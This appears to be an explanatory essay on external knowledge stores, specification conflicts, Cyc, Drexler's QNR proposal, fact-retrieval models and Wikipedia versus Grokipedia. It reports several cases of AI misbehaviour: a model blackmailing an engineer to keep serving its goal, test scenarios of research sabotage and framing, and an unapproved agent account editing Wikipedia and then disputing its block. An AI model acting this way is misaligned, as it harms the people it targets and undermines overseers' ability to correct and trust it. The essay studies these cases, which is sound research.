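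Any collection of rules will contain contradictions and gaps. Researchers at Anthropic compared how models responded to more than 300,000 generated scenarios. In over 70,000 of them, some models favoured a value that others opposed. Models broke their specifications 5 to 13 times as often in the scenarios where they disagreed most. The researchers attribute this to contradictions and vague wording in the specifications. Those scenarios may also be hard, but either way the specifications didn't settle how models should respond.

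Supporters of precedents reply that people can often agree on a case without agreeing on the principle behind it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues instead that the main benefit is that detailed examples can, at least in theory, guide a model more specifically than principles do. Its author has since begun working with researchers who develop the approach. One difficulty with precedents is deciding whether two cases are alike. A question about a game for adults and one about a game for children can share nearly every word, so their embeddings will be close, even though different privacy laws may apply. The experts' lists of relevant details would help if the software used them to select cases.

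Agreement also varies by place and over time. A store can handle part of this by labelling rules with a place and a date, as *Align on the Fly* does for provinces. It is harder to decide what to do when a local rule is unjust. *Align on the Fly* assumes that models should obey the rules made for people, so its system would pass on whatever the authorities had written. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instead forbids local adaptation, except for legal compliance, from overriding any principle above the level it calls "guideline". This protects users from some local pressure, but it lets one company choose which norms are fixed for everyone.

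Averages can completely hide disagreement. If ten people all rate a response 3 out of 5, the average is 3. It is also 3 if five people rate it 1 and five rate it 5, even though half of them find the response very inappropriate. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) raises a related objection to Delphi, whose makers called the Norm Bank descriptive, a record of what people happen to think. The critics argue that a model trained on it inevitably creates and reinforces norms once it gives verdicts, and that conflicting moral judgements share no common scale on which they could be merged.

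A store could keep the full spread of ratings, much as Wikidata lets editors record two birth years for one painter. A chatbot could then explain that people disagree. This works when a user asks for advice, but an AI system deciding whether to send an email has to choose one option.

Current models seem to have absorbed people's average priorities. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models from American and Chinese companies 3,000 dilemmas based on Reddit posts. Each option expressed one of ten basic values, such as security or achievement. They compared how often each model and each person chose each value. The correlation between any two models was at least 0.99, where 1 means an identical pattern, and the models matched the human average just as closely. Correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. A model can therefore match the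 average person almost perfectly and still have priorities opposed to those of some users.

### Knowing a rule and following it

Kutasov and colleagues quote a model that was about to blackmail an engineer. The model wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail", but went ahead so that it could keep serving its assigned goal. Retrieving a rule against blackmail would have given it no new information.

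Surveys of models' values point to a milder form of the same gap. Huang and colleagues also gave the models a standard values questionnaire, and the correlation between the values the models professed and the ones they chose in the dilemmas was only 0.32. It was 0.41 for the 47 people whose answers the researchers kept, so people did little better. Each correlation rests on just ten values, and preferring security in one dilemma is consistent with a general belief in freedom. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) also reports substantial gaps in six models, which varied with the culture and the topic.

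*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether models follow their developer's published rules, using another copy of the same model as the judge. Anthropic's model complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Some failures came from the wording of the rules. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm called for a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though this served the rule's purpose and could save a life.

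OpenAI's newer models score higher than GPT-4o on the company's own test of compliance with its Model Spec. For the test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 short conversations, each testing one clause. In one, a developer has told the chatbot to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking also graded all the answers, and models tend to favour their own work. The researchers limited this risk by giving the grader a short scoring guide for each conversation and checking the guides against human labels. The conversations are simple and contain no attempts to trick the model, so compliance may be lower in harder or adversarial ones.

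Results from Kutasov and colleagues suggest what makes a model adopt a norm. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| An AI system resists a similar temptation | 15% |
| The same, with the ethical reasons explained | about 3% |
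| The same, with nearly three times as many examples | about 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | about 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as the largest set of imitation scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. They also resembled the test much less, so the model is less likely to have just learned to recognise it. In the final step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer while consulting the relevant section of the constitution. This step was crucial, as misbehaviour was 19% without it. The trained model no longer needed to look up the constitution when answering.

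Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether their models had merely memorised the constitution. Models that recalled it better tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had absorbed some of its content. However, the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. This difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model that scored zero on the blackmail test.

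Outsiders have few ways to look for such gaps in ordinary use. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that some violations are hard to notice, since a user may never realise that a model has manipulated them. Such a user won't know to complain, even if a public rule forbids manipulation.

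## Keeping knowledge outside the model: Cyc, Drexler's proposal and a trained example

Most of the systems described so far add a store of facts or rules to a model that already holds a great deal of knowledge in its weights. A more ambitious approach keeps the knowledge outside the model from the start, so that people can read and correct what the system relies on. Attempts range from writing out common sense by hand to training a model not to memorise facts.

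### Forty years of hand-written common sense

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, started Cyc in 1984 to give computers the knowledge that people rarely bother to state. Encyclopedias don't record how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had, but anyone can answer the question. Yuxi Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, writes that Lenat expected the system to start learning by itself once people had entered enough knowledge, by reading texts and running its own scientific experiments. Cyc grew to about 30 million statements, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work.

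In the last year of his life, Lenat described the project in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), written with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models. They explain that Cyc's staff found missing knowledge by looking for what writers assumed readers already knew. For example, in "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that the wet head is the horse's because barns don't have heads. A staff member would note that horses have heads, generalise this to animals, and add that an animal normally has only one. Staff checked each rule by hand before entering it.

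Triples can't express much of this. For example, every Swede has a king and a mother, but only the king is the same for all of them. Cyc began with a structure like today's knowledge graphs, but by the late 1980s its staff had replaced it with CycL, a logical language that can express such differences and statements about other statements. General rules also save a lot of work. A graph would need about 100 million entries to record that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among 10,000 common kinds of living thing. Cyc's staff instead loaded the standard biological classification and added one rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one belongs to the other.

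Lenat and Marcus illustrate Cyc's reasoning with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Six rules bear on the question:

- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- People love their children.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- People who see an event know who did it and what they did.
- People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
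- When something makes people happy, they smile.

In logical notation, the rule about love is

for all x and y: (x is a person and x is a parent of y) ⇒ x loves y

The software starts by assuming that the person is not smiling. It concludes from the rules about daughters and love that the person loves this daughter. It then uses the rules about seeing and first steps to conclude that the person knows the daughter has accomplished something significant. That makes the person happy, and happy people smile, which contradicts the starting assumption. The software therefore rejects the assumption and answers yes.

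A user who asks why the system gave an answer gets the whole chain of reasoning, with the origin of each rule. This chain produced the answer, unlike a citation added afterwards.

But the chain is an argument rather than a proof, because nearly every rule has exceptions. Cyc therefore searches for arguments on both sides and gives more weight to the more specific one. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, where most people speak Basque at home, the rule about Vitoria outweighs the rule about Spain. Lenat and Marcus accept that long chains can still go wrong. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a six-step chain holds 94% of the time, but a 100-step chain holds only 37%. They report that Cyc often produces arguments of about 100 steps.

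### Why Cyc fell short

Cyc most likely failed to meet Lenat's goal because the manual work never tapered off. Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, found that larger teams usually got less done overall, partly because their work was less coherent. Cyc also never became able to take over the work by reading.

Cyc's reasoning also needed manual work. In principle, one general program can derive everything that follows from a set of logical rules. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, suggests that Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem. But Cyc's general program was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it. The team switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

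More than 1,100 specialised programs made Cyc usable. One stores chains of locations in advance, so Cyc can immediately determine that Austin is in the Milky Way. Another balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the staff asked experts how they avoided such long reasoning, and often wrote another program based on the answer. So a new field could require new reasoning methods as well as new rules.

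Language models learned much of the same common sense from ordinary text. Lenat and Marcus doubted that this would be enough. When they questioned ChatGPT about *Romeo and Juliet*, it answered that Romeo kills himself at the end, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Current models seldom make mistakes like that, and the paper's general claim that language models can't reason is out of date. Its criticism that they can't show where each step in their reasoning came from has held up better.

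Lenat and Marcus respond to the criticism that Cyc is slow by saying that it now answers many questions in seconds, and that most rival systems are fast because they use a much less expressive language. They also describe a project with the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, in which statistics linked patients' mutations to their diseases, but many of the links were noise. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. One chain ran from a mutation through a protein to early bone loss, and implied that the patient should also have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which the researchers could check in the patient database. Such explanations are valuable even if some are wrong, because their predictions can be checked. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes another project with the clinic, in which doctors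 would ask in plain English for patients suited to a study and see the reasoning behind each choice.

These examples don't show how often Cyc is right. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed. In *Cyc*, a summary of the 2025 essay, Yuxi Liu also blames Cycorp's secrecy and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Even if a knowledge base records the origin of every rule, outsiders may have no way to judge it.

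Lenat and Marcus's main answer was to combine language models with systems like Cyc. They conceded that Cyc's knowledge, language skills and speed were often not good enough, and language models are strong in all three. Cyc could challenge a model's false statements, generate billions of true ones for it to train on, work out the consequences of what a user has said, and supply explanations. A model could help Cyc grow by translating text into CycL.

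They tried the translation with GPT-3, using a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked nearly right to Cyc's staff at first, but it represented the date, rather than the person, as doing the touching. Newer models would probably do much better. The harder problem is that somebody still has to decide whether a well-formed rule is true, which was the slow part of building Cyc.

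### Drexler's shared store

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed keeping Cyc's idea of an external knowledge store but using machine learning to write its contents. Drexler (2021) argues in *Language for Intelligent Machines* that language models can read but are not fully literate, because they don't write down reliable knowledge for others to build on. People have accumulated knowledge by writing, and AI systems could do the same in a shared store.

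The store would hold *quasilinguistic neural representations*, or QNRs. These are graphs whose nodes carry embeddings. In a sentence, words carry the meaning and grammar connects them. In a QNR, embeddings take the place of words, and the links of the graph take the place of grammar. As a data structure, it could be written

G = (V, E, x)

where V is a set of nodes, E is a set of links between them, and x gives each node a list of numbers. Links can carry embeddings too.

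The daughter's first step shows the difference from Cyc. The right-hand column is an illustration, since Drexler doesn't use this example.

| | In Cyc | As a QNR |
|---|---|---|
| The child | A symbol for one individual, marked as a person | A node whose embedding describes this child |
| What she does | The symbol "Walking" | A node whose embedding stands for a toddler's unsteady walk |
| How they connect | A relation, "performer" | A link from the walk to the child |
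| Who writes it | Cycorp's staff | AI systems, in a form learned through training |

Cyc uses the same symbol for a toddler's walk and a soldier's march unless somebody adds separate ones. Embeddings, which are lists of numbers, can represent the two as similar but not identical. Drexler compares this with faces, which about 100 numbers can capture far more precisely than words can. But a person can't read an embedding the way they can read the symbol "Walking".

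Drexler's *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* (2022) argues that such stores are likely to appear because they are efficient. Researchers had found that a language model could recite the first 824 digits of pi, but adjusting a vast number of weights is an implausible way to store the 824th digit. Drexler therefore expected developers to move detailed knowledge into external stores and leave common sense and frequently used skills in the models. Cyc did nearly the reverse, since its staff wrote the common sense by hand and left most specific facts to outside databases.

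Drexler expects four benefits for alignment. One is *interpretability*, meaning that people can understand a system's knowledge. Training should tend to produce pieces of knowledge with separate meanings, and software could translate many of them into ordinary language. Even in the worst case Drexler considers plausible, people could tell that an entry was about stars and not molecules, but could not understand its content. That would help an auditor find entries on topics such as weapons, but not decide whether they are dangerous.

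The store could also help AI systems learn human values. The systems could read history, fiction, laws and court records, and build a model of what people care about, including where people disagree. Developers could train that model to take a description of an action and predict how people would describe their reaction to it. Drexler acknowledges the long-standing problem that what people say can differ from what they think, and from what they would think after more reflection.

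If each rule or concept has its own entry in the store, people can change it much as they would edit a list of statements. Because many systems read the same store, one correction could reach all of them, whatever each had learned from its own experience. But an editable store doesn't make a system use the corrected version. Researchers usually call a system *corrigible*, or open to correction, only if it doesn't resist being corrected. Drexler also allows for models that absorb the store's contents into their weights for everyday use, and these would need retraining after each correction.

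The last benefit is that a system choosing between actions could consult the store's model of human values to judge which results people would object to. This depends on the other three benefits, and on the system giving weight to what it finds. The models that blackmailed an engineer had a description of human values and noted that their action was blackmail, but did it anyway.

### Where the hidden knowledge goes

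Drexler published the 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, where one commenter raised an objection called "conservation of computation". The commenter argued that a powerful learning system, left alone, would probably represent the world in some complicated way that doesn't fit a simple graph. If developers force the system to use simple graphs that people can understand, and it still performs just as well, then the complicated knowledge has moved into whatever part of the system they left unconstrained.

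For example, suppose a hospital's system has to base its advice on a readable graph of symptoms and treatments. If training rewards good advice and the graph leaves out something useful, the model that reads the graph will learn the missing information itself. An inspector would see a clear and accurate graph, but the advice would depend partly on knowledge that isn't in it. The commenter expects this to get worse as learning methods improve, because developers would be working against the same process that makes the system useful. The commenter still finds the proposal helpful for understanding an AI's knowledge in broad outline, but thinks it offers no detailed guarantees.

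Drexler replies that where knowledge ends up depends on how developers distribute information, learning and capacity. The objection assumes a single agent with one powerful learning process, whereas Drexler expects many separate services. Driving a car, cleaning a house and managing a factory need different skills, and a system can learn any of them without learning quantum physics. Each service could have enough capacity for its task, but not vastly more, and send hard problems to other services. Drexler accepts, however, that systems need opaque networks to act skilfully and converse fluently.

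This reply is reasonable as design advice, since a small service has less room for hidden knowledge, but it has been less accurate as a forecast. Developers now sell single general-purpose models for programming, medical questions and much else, and these models have enough spare capacity for the objection to apply. Even in Drexler's design, the services that solve the hard problems would presumably need large models.

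Another commenter asked for a short mathematical definition of a QNR, and couldn't see how Drexler had defined a syntax for embeddings that generalises both logic and natural language. The formula above defines only a container, whereas syntax in logic also determines which combinations are statements and which conclusions follow from them. Cyc uses such rules to get from "people love their children" to "this person loves this daughter". If the node for "love" holds a list of numbers close to those for "affection" and "duty", it is unclear whether the conclusion still follows. Drexler points to methods that replace exact matching with degrees of similarity, but these give approximate conclusions, and errors could build up over a long chain of inferences, as they do in Cyc.

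The loose definition also weakens the prediction that QNRs will become common. Drexler writes that no sharp line separates them from the graphs and embeddings already in use, so almost any system that combines the two could count as fulfilling the prediction. The full report, *QNRs* (2021), makes the bolder and more easily tested claim that mature versions could replace today's opaque models with more capable and reliable ones.

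Another comment notes that neither the post nor the prospectus mentions drift. Words change meaning over time, and so do the internal representations of neural networks. An entry written in English in 2021 is still readable in 2026, but if a model writes an embedding and developers then retrain it, the new version may use different numbers for the same idea and misread everything the old one wrote. A store shared by many systems would need a stable common encoding and somebody to maintain it.

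### Training a model to look facts up

Researchers at Cornell University have since built small *limited memory language models* (LMLMs) that test part of Drexler's idea. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) originally called them "large memory language models". An LMLM learns to rely on a database from the beginning of its training, whereas ordinary retrieval adds documents to a model that has already memorised many facts.

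One example from Zhao and colleagues is a sentence that gives Napoleon's date of birth (15 August 1769), his birthplace (Ajaccio, in Corsica) and his mother's name (Letizia Bonaparte). They want the model's weights to hold the general knowledge that people are born on some date, in some place, to some mother, and the database to hold the particular date, place and name.

1. GPT-4o marks the specific facts in 1,000 documents. The researchers use these to train a smaller model, which marks the facts in a Wikipedia collection of about three billion tokens.
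2. Each marked fact becomes a triple in the database, such as (Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769). The result is 54.6 million triples.
3. The software inserts a lookup into the training text wherever a fact appears. After "Napoleon was born on", the text now contains a request for Napoleon's birth date and the value that the database returns.
4. The new model trains on this text but gets no penalty for failing to predict the returned values.

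The fourth step is called *masking*. A language model normally learns by predicting each token, and its penalty, or *loss*, is

loss = − Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

Without masking, if the model gives "1769" a probability of 1%, that token adds about 4.6 to the loss, and training changes the weights to make "1769" more likely. Masking leaves the returned values out of the loss, so training does not directly push the model to memorise them. The loss still penalises the model for failing to request the lookup. When the trained model writes a request, software finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value, and the model continues from there.

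Zhao and colleagues compared each model with a matching model trained on the same text without lookups. The biography score is the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports, reduced for very short answers. In the completion test, the model has five words in which to supply the word missing from a factual statement.

| Model | Weights | Biographies | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
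| Ordinary twin | 382 million | 14.0 | 52.0% |
| LMLM | 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1% |
| LMLM with the database switched off | 382 million | 12.8 | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5% |

The lookups more than doubled the model's biography score, bringing it close to that of a model 18 times as large. But even with the database, about two-thirds of the claims in its biographies lacked support, and both tests suit a model trained on Wikipedia. On a stricter version of the completion test, which counts only the first token, the LMLM scored 34.6% and its twin 34.5%.

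Ordinary retrieval remains competitive. With models of 355 million weights, the LMLM scored 23.9 on biographies against 20.1 for retrieval, but only 58.7% on completion against 75.8%. This comparison is rough because the baseline scores listed with it come from OpenAI's released GPT-2, which was trained on different text.

### Later models and unreadable queries

*Co-LMLM*, a July 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, removes the restriction to triples by storing short pieces of text copied from documents, each with a link to its source. The model also no longer writes its request in words. When it needs a fact, the software takes the model's internal state, which is a list of numbers, and finds the stored entry whose own list is most similar.

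To make this work, the researchers paired every marked fact with a question, such as "When was Napoleon born?" They trained the model to bring the two lists together:

loss = − log [ exp(f · q / τ) / Σ exp(f · qₖ / τ) ]

Here f is the list the model produces where the fact belongs, q is the list for the matching question, and the sum covers the matching question and all the others in the same batch. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss separates close matches. The loss is small when f is much more similar to q than to the lists for the other questions. Training therefore produces similar lists at places in different documents where the same fact belongs.

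A version with 360 million weights scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of difficult factual questions, compared with 1.3 for its ordinary counterpart. This very large gain is the fair comparison. The score is also about level with GPT-4o mini's and above Claude Sonnet 4.5's on the public leaderboard, but the test was designed to measure what models know from their weights, and the small model could search a store.

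Most of the model's errors on questions about obscure subjects came from fetching the wrong entry. Fewer came from failing to search, and the model rarely misused a fact once it had the right one. Forcing it to search before answering raised scores by up to 9.3 points.

The new design gives up some transparency for this accuracy. In the 2025 version, a reader could see that the model had queried Napoleon's birth date. Now the reader can see the retrieved text and its source, but not what the query was for. The commenter's objection to Drexler applies here too, because a list of numbers can carry information that nobody can read. Some other recent designs are even less transparent. *Co-LMLM* notes that models with built-in memory layers, including two from 2026, store learned numbers that people can't directly inspect or edit.

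Drift is also a practical problem because the addresses in the store are the model's own internal states, which further training could make out of date. The researchers leave open how to adapt the store when that happens. The stored text would still be readable, an advantage over a store made entirely of embeddings.

### Deleting a fact and checking what remains

If facts are stored outside the model, people should be able to remove one by deleting its entry. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. They deleted the entries for 5% of the data and compared the model with one that had never learned those facts. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two, and the model did as well as before on everything else. A leading method that removes facts by changing the weights made the model less useful in general. Deletion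 also worked for *Co-LMLM*.

This is good evidence for one part of corrigibility, but the test was easy in an important respect, because the authors were invented and the model could not have learned about them in its earlier training. A real person's details may appear in many sentences that the marking software missed, and the model can learn from each of those in the usual way.

Zhao and colleagues argue that changing a fact would be as simple as deleting one, but they only deleted entries in their main experiments. In *Co-LMLM*, correcting a fact may take more work because the store has an entry for every marked mention. If 50 documents give the same wrong birth date, an editor has to find and fix 50 entries, whereas Wikidata would need one edit. Because the model retrieves the nearest entry, it might retrieve a similar entry about somebody else after the matching one is deleted.

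The weights still hold some facts. The table shows results for the 360-million-weight *Co-LMLM* model trained on general web text, with its store switched on and off.

| Test | Ordinary twin | Store on | Store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| General quiz questions (TriviaQA) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Questions about obscure subjects (PopQA) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| Statement completion (T-REx) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
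| Biographies (FactScore) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Without its store, the model scored about half as high as its twin on quiz questions, so training did keep many facts out of the weights. It scored about two-thirds as high on statement completion, but some of its correct answers there may be good guesses. For example, the expected answer for the occupation of an Indian man born in 1968 is "actor", which a model could get right without any information about him. Oddly, the model scored higher than its twin on biographies even without the store. Perhaps it made fewer specific claims, in which case that test partly measures caution.

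Testing the model with the store switched off may also underestimate what the weights contain. The model was trained with a lookup before each fact, so blocking the lookup puts it in an unfamiliar situation. Zhao and colleagues have other evidence that masking works. When they trained a model on the fictional authors, it stayed poor at predicting the masked facts throughout, while a normally trained model soon memorised them. They acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

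If the objection to Drexler is right, larger models will keep more hidden knowledge. *Co-LMLM* allows a weak test, because the researchers trained two sizes of model on the same Wikipedia text. With the store off, going from 135 million to 360 million weights raised the completion score from 21.7 to 27.4 and the quiz score from 4.7 to 6.0, but scores on SimpleQA Verified and on obscure subjects fell slightly. These results are too mixed to settle the matter, and both models are tiny by current standards. Repeating the test at much larger sizes would show whether masking still works when a model can memorise much more.

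Even if it does, masking works only on knowledge that somebody can mark in a text. A birth date takes up a few words, so software can find it, move it to a store and leave it out of the loss. The knowledge that matters most for alignment, such as how to deceive a user or when to resist correction, comes from patterns across millions of documents, so there is no particular phrase to mask or database entry to delete.

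## Wikipedia and Grokipedia: who decides what the knowledge base says

When facts move from a model's weights to a knowledge base, whoever edits the knowledge base controls them. Chatbots cite both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and almost a million people do so each year, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). A language model writes Grokipedia's articles, and readers can only propose changes.

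### How Wikipedia settles on a text

Wikipedia's article on Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, states that he signed the "Heartbeat Bill" in 2019 and that it prohibits abortions once a fetal heartbeat is detectable. Suppose an editor wants to add that DeWine is a "longstanding pro-life advocate". Wikipedia's *verifiability* rule requires that readers be able to find the claim in a reliable published source. Its *neutral point of view* rule requires an article to present the main views in such sources fairly and in proportion. Even if the editor cites a good source, others might object that "pro-life" is one side's name for itself.

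An editor who objects to a change can *revert* it, which restores the previous version. The two editors should then discuss it on the article's talk page. People who keep reverting each other risk a block, and administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, can protect a page so that only established accounts can edit it. All the versions and arguments stay public. The text needs no formal approval and stands until someone gathers enough support to change it.

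Wikipedia's verifiability rule requires reliable sources to support claims, which doesn't guarantee that the claims are true. If every reliable source repeats the same mistake, editors will normally repeat it too until a source corrects it.

A lot therefore depends on which sources count as reliable. Editors have argued about some sources so often that they keep a list of the outcomes, called Perennial Sources. It covers 880 websites, with labels such as "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "blacklisted", and serves more as guidance than as a binding rule. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found that about 22% of the Wikipedia articles they examined cite at least one "generally unreliable" source.

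Editors also settle disputes about conduct in the open. In early March 2026, they noticed that an AI agent was running an account called TomWikiAssist. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026), the agent chose which articles to work on and made changes without human approval. Wikipedia requires operators of automated accounts to get permission first, and this operator hadn't. Editors discussed the case at length on the account's talk page and asked who was behind it. One editor also posted text designed to shut down any agent built on Anthropic's Claude models, but it didn't work. The account was blocked indefinitely.

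A blog post in the agent's name said the block followed the rules but described the edits as accurate and properly cited. The operator, a technology executive named Bryan Jacobs, had wanted to fill gaps in Wikipedia and called the block an overreaction. The block didn't depend on whether the edits were accurate. Volunteers have to check what others add, and an agent running around the clock can add text faster than they can read it.

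### What the consensus measures

A settled Wikipedia article records what the editors who took part were willing to accept, based on sources they trust. Sometimes very few take part, even in decisions that affect the whole site. Quartz reports that English Wikipedia's 2026 rule on model-written text, which covers about seven million articles, passed by 40 votes to 2. An article about a small village may reflect one editor's reading of a single book.

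Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, each with its own editors and rules. German Wikipedia adopted its own ban on model-written articles in February 2026, with almost two-thirds of participants in favour, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Smaller editions have fewer people to notice mistakes. A model that uses only the English edition reflects the consensus of that edition's editors.

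Musk and other critics argue that this consensus leans left. The evidence partly supports them. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) summarises earlier studies, which found Wikipedia mostly neutral but less so on politics. They found that many of its articles on US politics were biased, though the amount and direction of the bias changed over time. One common explanation is that Wikipedia's editors come from a narrow range of groups.

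Greenstein and Zhu found in 2018 that Wikipedia articles show less bias the more often people revise them. This suggests that editors with different views correct each other, at least on pages that attract many of them. The finding is less reassuring about pages that few people revise. The correction is also limited to the sources that editors accept. If they wrongly distrust newspapers on one side, even an editor who faithfully follows the neutrality rule will write a slanted article.

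### The ban on model-written text

In November 2025 English Wikipedia adopted a guideline against using large language models to write new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026 editors replaced it with one that prohibits using the models to generate or rewrite any article content, because such text often violates the site's core policies. For example, a model may cite a source that doesn't support its claim, or draw a conclusion that no source has published.

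The guideline has two exceptions:

- Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, and may use some of them after checking that the model hasn't added content or changed the meaning.
- They may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation requires a label on the raw translation until somebody skilled in both languages has reviewed it.

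The main practical reason for the guideline was workload. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an editor who said colleagues were overwhelmed by reports about model-written text. In *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026), Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, told Adair that an agent can cause disruption on a much larger scale than a person can, even one using a language model.

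The ban is hard to enforce because nobody can reliably tell from style alone whether a model wrote something. The guideline warns that some people naturally write like language models. Editors therefore need more evidence than style before punishing anyone, and should check whether the text meets the content policies and look at the person's other recent edits. An editor who secretly uses a model but checks its output carefully will probably escape notice, so the ban mostly catches careless use, which does the most harm.

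Data Phoenix reports that the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit group, paid people to translate articles into English with chatbots. Wikipedia's editors found that some translations had gone online without review, and they imposed stricter standards on the group's translators.

David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that the rule isn't strict enough. Adair later argued that the rule misses opportunities, because models are good at finding obscure details that Wikipedia's overworked editors overlook. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, takes a middle position in Kitson (2026), *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*. He doesn't trust models to edit directly, but thinks agents could alert editors to news they would otherwise miss.

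### How a false claim can circulate

The ban also protects the systems that rely on Wikipedia. Without it, a model's mistake could return to other models as a trusted fact:

1. A model writes an article about a singer and invents a date.
2. An encyclopedia publishes the article.
3. A chatbot retrieves the article and repeats the date, now with a citation.
4. Developers train the next model on the encyclopedia, so the date enters its weights.

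After the last step, the model and the encyclopedia contain the same error, so comparing them would not reveal it. Saeed and Razniewski, for instance, checked the claims in their model-written encyclopedias mostly against Wikipedia. If Wikipedia had contained many invented claims from similar models, the models they tested would have seemed more accurate than they were.

PolitiFact (2025) found an example of the first two steps on Grokipedia. Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist was a copy of Wikipedia's with one added sentence, which said that the singer's father had died in May 2021 and cited an article from 2017. Anyone who opened the source would have seen the problem, but a chatbot that trusted the encyclopedia would have repeated the claim.

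Model-written text has reached Wikipedia too. Staff at Wiki Education, which trains new editors, noticed more and more of it in articles during the first half of 2025, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. They recognised it by signs such as bulleted lists in odd places, and didn't always consider it harmful. Such signs can't show how much false information the text contained.

### What Grokipedia copied and what it added

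Musk's case for Grokipedia is that a model can correct Wikipedia systematically. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that xAI's model, Grok, would go through a Wikipedia page, identify what is true, partly true, false or missing, and then remove the falsehoods, correct the half-truths and add the missing context. Supporters hoped this would also remove what they regarded as liberal bias.

Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded almost all of the 885,279 articles in Grokipedia at its launch and compared them with the matching Wikipedia articles. They cut each article into overlapping chunks of 250 tokens, computed an embedding for every chunk, and measured how close the embeddings were, with 1 being the closest possible match. Just over half of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Those articles averaged 0.90, and the rest averaged 0.77. These numbers measure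 similarity of meaning, so 0.77 doesn't mean that xAI copied 77% of the words.

Some articles without the notice were also copied. The one on an Indian power station reproduced Wikipedia's opening sentences, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Grokipedia therefore can't serve as an independent check on Wikipedia, since the two often agree only because one copied the other.

The sources differ more than the text. The table compares the two encyclopedias using Wikipedia's own ratings.

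| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles with at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without the Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

The last two rows exaggerate the difference somewhat, because Grokipedia's articles are longer and cite about twice as many sources, so each has more chances to include a bad one. It would also be unfair to judge Musk's encyclopedia only by the standards of Wikipedia, which he rejects. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with outside ratings of websites. High-quality sites again made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations (21.3%, compared with 27.4% for Wikipedia), and very low-quality sites made up a larger share. Grokipedia cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, 42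 times, while the matching Wikipedia articles never did. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, a possible conflict of interest, but the researchers published their data and code.

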